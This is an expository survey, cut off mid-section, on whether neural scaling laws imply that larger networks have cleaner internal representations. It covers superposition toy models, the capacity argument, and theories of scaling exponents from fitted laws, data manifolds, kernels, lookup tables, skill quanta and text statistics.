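# Scale and the structure of neural network representations: what scaling-law papers assume and what the evidence shows

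## What it means for a representation to be structured or localised

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Training by gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Between input and output, the network produces intermediate lists of numbers, called internal representations, that no engineer designed.

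A neural network can be "organised" in at least five different senses, and it can be organised in one sense without the others. Larger networks reach lower loss with great regularity, and many people infer that they are also better organised inside, with each thing the network has learned in its own place. This inference combines several claims.

Loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. It is roughly A/N^α for some constants A and α, so every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor. With α = 0.1, a doubling reduces the loss by about 7%, whether the network grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The literature review in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) records that researchers have fitted such laws in several domains since 2017.

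"Scale" can mean more parameters, more training data or more training steps. All three tend to lower the loss, and developers usually increase them together, but only adding parameters changes the network's dimensions. The extra parameters can make the network deeper, by adding layers, or wider, by lengthening the lists of numbers that pass between layers.

### Neurons, hidden states and features

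The list of numbers that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden state, and its length, m, is the width. We can picture the hidden state as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer also has a feed-forward part (the MLP), whose units, called neurons, each apply a simple nonlinear function to a single number. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

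The activation function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis. The hidden state between a transformer's layers has no such function acting on its coordinates, so they are not neurons in this sense, and the architecture gives no obvious reason for any one of them to be meaningful.

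A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code". This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or only properties that humans can understand. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

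Most work in the area assumes that features are directions in the hidden space. Feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the hidden state is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

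A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a language model has to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) using hidden states of at most a few thousand dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, however, can grow exponentially with m. A network that uses them can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which an active feature shows up faintly in the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

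### Six features in three dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to study this trade-off. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its error in the loss. The network compresses the n values into m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a set of learned offsets.

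Liu and colleagues use the case of n = 6 features and m = 3 dimensions as their illustration. One solution gives three features an axis each and drops the other three. The alternative keeps all six and lets them overlap. The neatest version of this uses both ends of every axis. Feature 1 points along the positive half of the first axis and feature 2 along the negative half. The other two pairs do the same on the remaining axes, so the six vectors end at the corners of an octahedron.

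If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, its readout is t and the readout for feature 2 is −t. ReLU sets the −t to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. The reconstruction fails only when the features at both ends of an axis are active together and cancel.

How much that matters depends on how often it happens. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the case of one axis and two on-off features, each active independently with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the axis gives 2p², because both readouts fail, but only when both features are on, which has probability p². With three axes and six features, both errors triple. At p = 1/100, the solution that drops three features has an error of 0.03 and the octahedron has an error of 0.0006, fifty times less. The two errors are equal at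 p = 1/2.

Importance also affects whether two features should share a dimension. If errors on the two features are weighted by I₁ and I₂, sharing gives a loss of (I₁ + I₂)p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of I₂p, so sharing is better when p is below I₂/(I₁ + I₂). If the first feature is 99 times as important as the second, that threshold is 1/100. Rare features of similar importance therefore tend to share dimensions, while a common or very important feature tends to get its own.

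Training produces solutions of this kind. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They also trained the case of six features in three dimensions, with the features in two correlated groups of three. Training tended to produce the octahedron, with the two features in each opposite pair coming from different groups.

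The ReLU is essential. Without it the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the first sum rewards representing a feature and the second charges for every overlap. Nothing filters the interference out, and it never pays to keep more than m features.

In this toy model, when there were many more equally important features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features that the network learned. The number of features per dimension depended on sparsity and hardly at all on width.

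Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far this applies to real networks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and states that neurons with several unrelated meanings do not prove it.

### Five kinds of order

At least five properties go by the name of structure:

- Localisation: one neuron, or a few, carries the feature.
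- Low overlap: the directions of different features are close to perpendicular.
- Linear readout: a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates recovers the feature's value.
- Separable circuits: a subset of components and connections performs one task's computation, and other tasks make little use of it.
- Spectral concentration: a weight matrix does most of its stretching along a few directions. Any matrix stretches space by fixed amounts, its singular values, along a set of perpendicular singular directions. The spectrum is concentrated when a few of those values are much larger than the rest.

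Rotation is the simplest example of how a representation can lose localisation but keep its structure. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so the representation is no longer localised. The directions are still perpendicular, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations still recovers each feature exactly, and the singular values are unchanged.

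Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated features) result from the choice of coordinates, and that superposition has to be defined by the angles between feature directions. Rotation does not change the toy model's behaviour, because the outputs depend on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same when W is replaced with OW for any rotation O. Neurons with a nonlinearity cannot be rotated freely in this way, which can favour features that align with the neuron axes. Even then, the feature directions need not match the axes, because the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this point to explain why one neuron can respond to both city names and date formats.

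A feature can also be localised and still overlap heavily with another. In the octahedron, each feature lies on a single axis, so it is, read literally, perfectly localised. But another feature points in exactly the opposite direction along that axis, so the two overlap as much as two features can.

A linear readout can recover features exactly even when their directions overlap, as long as the directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. For example, suppose two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an overlap of 0.8. If the activation is (h₁, h₂), then h₁ − (4/3)h₂ gives the first feature exactly and (5/3)h₂ gives the second, though the large weights would amplify any noise.

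Once features outnumber dimensions, exact linear readout of every combination is impossible, and how well linear readout can still work depends on how many features are active together. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that one fixed linear map can read a very large number of overlapping features to within a small error, provided the width grows roughly as the square of the number active at once. At the other extreme, in their example of two on-off features on a single axis, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout explains nearly all of it as they become rare. Researchers often look for features by fitting linear probes, which are simple linear predictors, to hidden states, but a mediocre probe score does not mean that the feature is absent.

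Circuits involve computation, which the earlier examples left out. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature needs two neurons if it shares none. With three features and six neurons, training produced three circuits with no neurons in common. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the result depended on sparsity. Each neuron was used for one feature when features were dense, and for many at the highest sparsity. In that sparsest network, the inputs and targets still had one coordinate per feature, so localisation, low overlap and linear readout all held there, even though no neuron between them was used for only one feature.

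Of the five, spectral concentration fits the idea of structure least well. For the octahedron, WWᵀ is twice the identity matrix, and for the solution that keeps three features and drops three, it is the identity. The three singular values are equal within each solution, so spectral concentration doesn't distinguish the overlapping code from the dedicated one. Conversely, if three features each have their own axis but their directions have lengths 10, 1 and 0.1, one singular direction accounts for 99% of the squared total, even though the features are fully separated. A concentrated spectrum may reveal a good deal about how strongly a layer amplifies some directions, but very little about whether it represents features separately.

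### The argument from size to structure

The usual reason for expecting larger networks to be cleaner is an argument about capacity. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Small networks overlap their features because they lack room.
2. Larger networks have more room.
3. Training uses the extra room to separate features that the smaller network already had, and not to add new ones.
4. Once features are separate, the computations that use them form clean circuits.

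A related argument appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 forum post about the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. As its author understood Olah, mid-sized models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead, while stronger models have crisper concepts. The example given is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The post illustrates the idea with a graph in which interpretability dips and then recovers as models get stronger.

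Olah later played the graph down. In a reply under another post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he called it a "vague intuition" from a talk in about 2017. He listed rival explanations for the trend, including that larger models may sometimes store fewer features in superposition and that the pattern might be peculiar to vision models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the trend held for language models at all, since one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

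Elhage and colleagues also drew on this argument in their working definition of a feature, hoping that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to each property that smaller networks mix together. Before running their test, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave a version of the argument in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* as one reason to expect clearer units in bigger vision models.

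The least qualified statement comes from Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who write that small networks cram features together while larger ones "gradually give each feature its own direction". They cite the toy models of Elhage and colleagues for this phase transition. They use the claim to support a policy proposal in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, which is that regulators should make leading AI companies publish a small model alongside each large one, so that outsiders can develop safety methods on the small model and transfer them to the large one.

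The cited paper does not support that claim. The transitions in its toy models occur as sparsity and relative importance change, not as the network grows, and the paper lists as an open question whether superposition should "go away if we just scale enough". The proposal may not need the claim, since it requires that feature directions in small and large models correspond, which could be true at any level of overlap.

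A broader belief often underlies the capacity argument. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) use "representational optimism" to mean the hope that good representations develop on their own as data and compute grow. They call it "rarely stated outright" and attribute its appeal to the thought that performance could hardly improve unless the underlying representation did too. This reasoning doesn't depend on capacity. It treats lower loss as a sign of better order, and the octahedron is a small counterexample because it has the lower loss but also the greater overlap.

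Of the four premises, the one about small networks is partly right. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives "room" an exact meaning. Each feature has a capacity between 0 and 1,

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

which is the share of a dimension that it has to itself, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. So a narrow network really does have to choose between dropping features and overlapping them. The choice is not the only source of mixed neurons, though. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis as the view that polysemanticity comes from limited width, but Shi and colleagues review experiments in which neurons came to respond to several features even though every feature could have had its own dimension. There, random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and the training setup kept them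 there.

Wider networks have a larger total capacity m by simple arithmetic. Other kinds of scale do not necessarily increase capacity, because a network of fixed width has the same m after ten times the data or training.

It is plausible that a network with separate features will also have clean circuits, but this doesn't always happen. Elhage and colleagues note that early successes in tracing circuits through vision models depended on neurons that each represented one thing. Yet their absolute-value network mixed the computation between its input and output, even though the features at both ends were perfectly separate.

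The premise about how training uses the extra dimensions is the most doubtful, because training could use them in more than one way. In the octahedron, six features have half a dimension each, for a total of 3. Doubling the width raises the total to 6, which is enough to give each of the six features a whole dimension or to hold twelve features at half a dimension each. Either change can lower the loss. In the toy model with strong overlap, the loss falls roughly as 1/m even if the overlap remains.

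Networks do separate features when there is nothing else to learn. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) fixed the number of features at 512 and varied the number of neurons. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones (neurons that respond to a single feature), and in one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron each. But human language may, for practical purposes, have an unlimited supply of features. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain information about people with only modest public presences, including themselves, who presumably appear in much less than one token in a million. A wider network might separate "Python code" from its neighbours or learn a few thousand more such people. Which it does depends on how quickly the value of new features falls off, and nobody had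 measured this for real text when Elhage and colleagues posed the question.

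## What scaling-law papers assume about representations

Papers that fit scaling curves to losses assume nothing about how a network is organised inside. Papers that try to explain the curves do, but hardly any assume that networks become cleaner inside as they grow. Most treat networks of every size as equally orderly and assume that larger ones have more of the same kind of structure. Scaling laws are still easy to confuse with the capacity argument, because both connect size with improvement.

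### What the fitted laws contain

Joel Hestness and colleagues reported power laws for several kinds of task in 2017. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then fitted the best-known early laws for text. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors, on up to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful, the loss was close to

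L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. A similar law held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula to parameters and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens.

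*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for C4, a large collection of web text: E ≈ 1.869, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488, and about 0.353 for both exponents. With one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.869, 0.349 and 0.347, which add up to a loss of 2.565. Doubling the parameters reduces the second term to 0.273 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the loss falls to 2.489.

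The formula has no term for width, the angles between features or the number of features per neuron. It therefore predicts the same loss whether each feature has its own neuron or is spread over thousands.

The experiments behind the laws support this. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs had higher losses, but over a wide range of sizes the two architectures' losses differed only by a constant factor.

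Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, works out what this freedom of shape means for superposition. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width, so a network with 40 layers of width 1,000 has about as many parameters as one with 10 layers of width 2,000. The fitted law predicts about the same loss for both. But the deeper network has 40,000 hidden-state dimensions in total, and the wider one has 20,000. If both learned the same million features and kept each in a single layer, the deeper network would hold 25 features per dimension and the wider one 50.

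Katta concludes that we must give up either the belief that superposition fully explains how networks store features or the belief that equally good networks trained on the same data learn the same features. This seems too strong, because the argument assumes that both networks pack features as tightly as the features' sparsity allows, and the deeper network might have spare capacity. The example does show that networks at the same point on a loss curve can have quite different amounts of overlap.

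A model with lower loss is not necessarily larger. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, with the same compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). If greater capacity makes representations cleaner, Gopher's should be cleaner, but if low loss is a sign of good internal order, Chinchilla's should be. The formula gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

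The formula also has limits as a description of loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it fits Hoffmann and colleagues' data well but predicts the loss of larger training runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The exponents also depend on what the fit includes. In the C4 example, the parameter term falls with an exponent of 0.353, but the total loss, which includes the constant floor E, falls at that point as if its exponent were only about 0.05. This is one reason Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no floor, found an exponent of 0.076, far below the roughly 0.35 found in fits with a floor. The difference matters for any theory that tries to predict the exponent.

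Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which holds more or less regardless of a gas's microscopic details, and wrote that the "statistical mechanics" behind the scaling laws was still missing. They also warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide qualitative changes in what a model can do. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, argue that the laws describe a model's external behaviour but reveal little about how it organises its representations.

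### Cutting up the data manifold

Several groups have tried to explain how loss falls when either parameters or data are the bottleneck. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct theories.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as approximating a smooth function. If the right output depends on d numbers, each between 0 and 1, we can divide that d-dimensional space into N = s^−d small cubes with sides of length s and approximate the function separately in each one. If each approximation is linear, its error is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

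ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that a network can independently adjust about as many pieces as it has parameters. Under this conjecture, the toy calculation gives a scaling law with α ≈ 4/d.

The dimension d is the intrinsic dimension of the "data manifold", not the size of the input. It counts the independent ways in which the properties relevant to the task vary. If d is 8, the exponent is 0.5, and quadrupling the number of parameters halves the loss. If d is 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

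To test this, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in a network's last hidden layer. In experiments where "student" networks learned to imitate random "teacher" networks, 4/α closely matched the estimated dimension. For GPT-type language models, however, 4/α was about 53, while the estimate of d was at least 90. This is a poor match, but it doesn't refute the theory, which only requires α to be at least 4/d because a function with some special simplicity can be easier to learn than a generic one. The derivation concerns the excess loss (the loss above the floor), and using the exponent of that loss for α makes the match worse. With α = 0.35, 4/α is only about 11.

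*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to dataset size. If D training examples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the error shrinks with it. The paper's teacher–student experiments fitted this well, but the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard image datasets.

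In this theory, a larger network represents the data in the same way but at a finer resolution. Sharma and Kaplan predict that all networks in the power-law range place the data on a manifold of the same dimension. In their teacher–student and image experiments, the measured dimension changed by only about 10% as the networks grew. The derivation is the same whether the manifold's directions line up with individual neurons or are spread across all of them. If a task splits into independent parts, the theory allows but does not require the network to learn each part with its own sub-network. When it does, the part with the largest dimension sets the scaling exponent.

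### Features that never move

Other theories keep the features fixed. The model computes a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …, and training changes only the weights θ. Kernel models and random-feature models are of this type. Researchers find them attractive because they can calculate the loss directly.

Across a dataset, the values of such features vary more along some perpendicular directions than others, and the amount of variation along each direction is called its eigenvalue. Bahri and colleagues consider the case where the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^−(1+a). A model with P features captures roughly the P directions with the largest eigenvalues, and its loss comes from the rest. The sum of i^−(1+a) over all i greater than P is proportional to P^−a, so the power law in the eigenvalues produces a power law in the loss. If the features are smooth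 functions on a d-dimensional manifold, a is proportional to 1/d, which connects this theory to the previous one.

A real neural network becomes a fixed-feature model in one version of the infinite-width limit. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons, whose output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √m. The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is proportional to 1/√m, so a training step moves those weights by about that much. Each neuron's contribution is also divided by √m, so its move changes the output by only about 1/m. Across all m neurons, these changes add up to a total that does not shrink as m grows.

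So the network as a whole learns while each neuron's response hardly changes. With 10,000 neurons, each response changes about a hundredth as much as it would if that neuron had to do all the learning alone. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, this change shrinks to zero, and the network trains as a linear model on the features that its random starting weights produce. The neural tangent kernel describes this training.

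Scale brings no feature learning here. Training leaves the features as random as they were at the start, so it separates nothing, and a wider network's features are no cleaner than a narrow one's. Extra width still lowers the loss. Bahri and colleagues explain that a network of finite width differs from the infinite one by random fluctuations, which contribute an error proportional to 1/m whatever the dataset or architecture. They call this variance-limited scaling, as distinct from resolution-limited scaling, in which a shortage of parameters or data restricts how much of the manifold a network can resolve. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls every power law with an exponent of one "trivial scaling".

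The features stay frozen because the output is divided by √m. If the output is instead divided by m, and the learning rate grows in proportion to m, training changes each neuron's weights and the output by amounts that stay roughly constant as width grows. This is the mean-field parameterisation, and the maximal-update parameterisation achieves the same for deep networks. Both allow features to form even at infinite width, but the choice of scaling alone does not determine whether those features are separate or overlapping.

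Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that language models learn features of syntax and meaning during training, so theories that assume fixed features offer limited guidance about them. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), which studies scaling using the neural tangent kernel, also says it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to language models.

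### Learning by lookup

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, did without geometry altogether. The learner is a lookup table. Every example is one item from an endless list, together with a label, and the learner records the label. It makes an error only when it meets an item for the first time. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

Σᵢ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

which is the chance that the next item is i and that none of the first n were, added up over all items.

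Many kinds of data contain a few very common items and many rare ones. In text, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Hutter shows that if the probability θᵢ of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(a+1), the error falls as n^(−a/(a+1)), where n is the number of training examples. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every item more common than one in n, and most of the error comes from rarer items. With a = 1, the error falls as n^−0.5, so it halves when the data quadruples.

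If the probabilities instead fall exponentially with rank, the error is about 1/n, which is much faster than real networks improve. With a finite number of equally common items, the error decays exponentially. Hutter also tried the model on a text file of about 20,000 words. The power law fitted reasonably well at first but then broke down, because the vocabulary of a single file is finite.

Hutter calls the model, a lookup table, "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning. It cannot generalise from one item to a similar one, and because its size is unlimited, it yields no scaling law for parameters. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) replaces isolated items with layers of rules, which brings the model closer to language. The learner acquires a rule once the rule's effect on correlations is detectable in the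 data.

Hutter's table is fully localised, with each item stored in its own slot. More data fills more slots without making the filled ones better organised.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace Hutter's table entries with skills, which they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that, for example, retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. The name alludes to Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the other use of "quantization" in machine learning, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits.

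The model makes three hypotheses. First, prediction breaks down into discrete skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Third, the frequencies with which the skills are needed follow a power law.

The scaling law follows in a few steps. Let skill k be needed on a fraction pₖ of examples, with

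pₖ = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where ζ(a+1) is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. Assume that each example needs exactly one skill, and that lacking it always costs the same extra loss, Δ. A network that has learned the first n skills then pays Δ on every example that needs a later one. Its excess loss is

Δ Σₖ>ₙ pₖ ≈ (Δ/ζ(a+1)) ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = Δ n^−a / (a ζ(a+1))

so it falls as n^−a. Take a = 0.5. After 100 skills, the network still lacks what it needs on about 7.6% of examples. After 400 the figure is 3.8%, and after 1,600 it is 1.9%. Four times as many skills halve the excess loss every time.

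Michaud and colleagues suppose that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a network with N parameters has room for N/C skills and its loss falls as N^−a. They also suppose that the network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. The last skill it can learn from D examples is the one for which Dpₙ = τ, which makes n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)). The loss then falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), the same exponent as in Hutter's table. If a = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times as many parameters or, because a/(a+1) is 1/3, eight times as much data.

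The paper demonstrates the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, at a certain network size or amount of data, and mostly learned the frequent ones first. The average loss over all 500 subtasks was smooth and close to the predicted power law.

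The quantization model fits real language models less well. It requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies a data exponent of about 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the training-step exponent. It proposes a "domino" variant in which, with certain optimisers, the time to reach the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n. This makes the parameter and training-step exponents equal, which seems closer to published results.

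The theory assumes that a network's skills are separable units, that it learns each one whole and with the same resources, and that no skill depends on another. Michaud and colleagues think discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than one. They also note that parameters in the theory only limit the number of skills, whereas in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

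Of all the theories of scaling, this one comes closest to describing a network as a collection of separate parts, but it doesn't support the capacity argument. A skill takes C parameters and is equally separate from its neighbours whether the network is small or large. All the extra parameters in a larger network go to new skills, whereas the capacity argument needs them to go to separating old ones. A skill also doesn't have to sit on one neuron, since a module could involve thousands of neurons in many layers, as long as the other modules didn't disturb it.

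### The missing cost of overlap

Liu and colleagues say that the kernel theories, Hutter's table and the quantization model implicitly assume weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, without interference. They do not list Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory.

The theories divide features (or items, or skills) into those the network has learned and those it has not, then add up the error from the unlearned ones. This assumes that learned features cause no errors in each other. The octahedron keeps all six of its features, so this method gives it an error of zero, even though interference between the features still causes some error.

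Liu and colleagues checked the count in their own version of the toy model, where they could adjust the degree of superposition separately from the data. With weak superposition, the count predicted the loss well. If the frequency of the i-th feature was proportional to i^−(a+1), the loss fell roughly as m^−a, and it followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the count predicted almost no loss, but the networks still had some, and this loss fell with width at a different rate.

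These theories all assume that the things a network has learned do not interfere with each other. They assume this only implicitly, since a lookup table has no directions that could overlap, and Michaud and colleagues made no claim about the angles between features. It is still a substantial assumption about internal order, and to this extent critics who find a hidden premise in the scaling literature are right. But the theories make it for networks of every size, so they leave no interference in small networks for larger ones to remove.

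### Exponents from the statistics of text

Until recently, no theory could predict a language model's scaling exponent from its training text. Cagnetta and colleagues have now done this for the data exponent, using two measurements.

Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor as the number of preceding tokens considered, n, increases, and its distance from that floor is proportional to n^−γ. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−c. A training set of D tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√D, which hides any weaker correlation. The furthest distance at which a correlation is still detectable, n*, therefore satisfies (n*)^−c ≈ D^(−1/2), so n* grows as D^(1/(2c)).

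Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a network quickly learns to make good use of all the context within this distance. Its excess loss is what remains uncertain given n* tokens of context, and it falls as

D^(−γ/(2c))

The measured values for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, were γ = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. With these values, ten times as much data would extend the usable context by a factor of about 3.7 and reduce the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on the two datasets followed the predicted slopes closely.

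The test has some limits. Counting word sequences directly is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Several architectures gave consistent values, however. The usable contexts in their experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, far fewer than current models handle. Still, the theory has no adjustable constants and predicts a number that had to be taken from the loss curve in earlier theories.

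The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues includes almost no description of the network. It assumes that the network learns quickly within the usable context, and any arrangement of features that allows this would do. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. A related derivation, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), also starts from the data. It uses word frequencies to derive the growth of vocabulary, then the growth of information in longer passages, and finally the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues consider its model of text highly stylised. They also cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the training data contained none, so the statistics of the data may not fully explain scaling laws.

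### Structure as an open hypothesis

Some researchers propose, as a hypothesis to test, that scale changes a network's internal structure. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) suggests that predictable improvements in behaviour result from predictable changes in internal computation. It contrasts this view with theories that treat networks as tables, such as those of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues.

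Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, to predict sequences from a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on this task encode those probabilities in their last layer, where a linear probe can read them out. Over 10 million training steps, the excess loss and the probe's error fell together, each roughly as a power law.

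This is evidence that linear readout, one of the five kinds of order, can improve as the loss falls. But only the number of training steps varied, not network size. In one run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts claims only a correlation and leaves the effect of adding parameters to future work.

Among the accounts of scaling, only the lookup table depends on full localisation:

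| Account of scaling | What it assumes about internal structure | Does it need localised features? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted laws for parameters and data | Nothing | No |
| Data manifold | Networks of all sizes map the data to a manifold of the same dimension, and larger ones resolve it more finely | No |
| Fixed features (kernel models) | Features keep their initial form, and training only changes their weights in the output | No |
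| Lookup table | Each item has its own slot and shares it with nothing | Yes |
| Quantization model | Skills are discrete, and a network learns each one whole, without interference from the others | No, but skills must be separable; one skill may span many neurons |
| Statistics of text | The network quickly learns to use all the context in which correlations are detectable | No |

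## Overlapping features and why loss still falls with width

Most theories of scaling count the features a network has not learned and leave out the errors that learned features cause in one another. Liu and colleagues built a theory on those errors, in which a wider network has lower loss because its features overlap less, even if no feature has its own dimension.

### A toy model with adjustable overlap

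They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which compresses n features into m dimensions and reconstructs them. Feature i is on with probability pᵢ and, when on, has a random strength between 0 and 2. The features are numbered from most to least common. In most experiments, an average of one feature was on at a time.

The network computes h = Wᵀx and reconstructs the features as y = ReLU(Wh + b). Row i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The loss is the squared difference between x and y, summed over all features. The loss weights every feature's error equally, so a common feature affects the loss more than a rare one only because it is on more often.

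In the original experiments, the amount of superposition depended on the data. Liu and colleagues controlled it separately from the data with weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Enough weight decay shrinks the rows for rare features to almost zero, so the network drops those features. They also used negative weight decay, which pushes the length of every row towards 1 and so keeps rare features.

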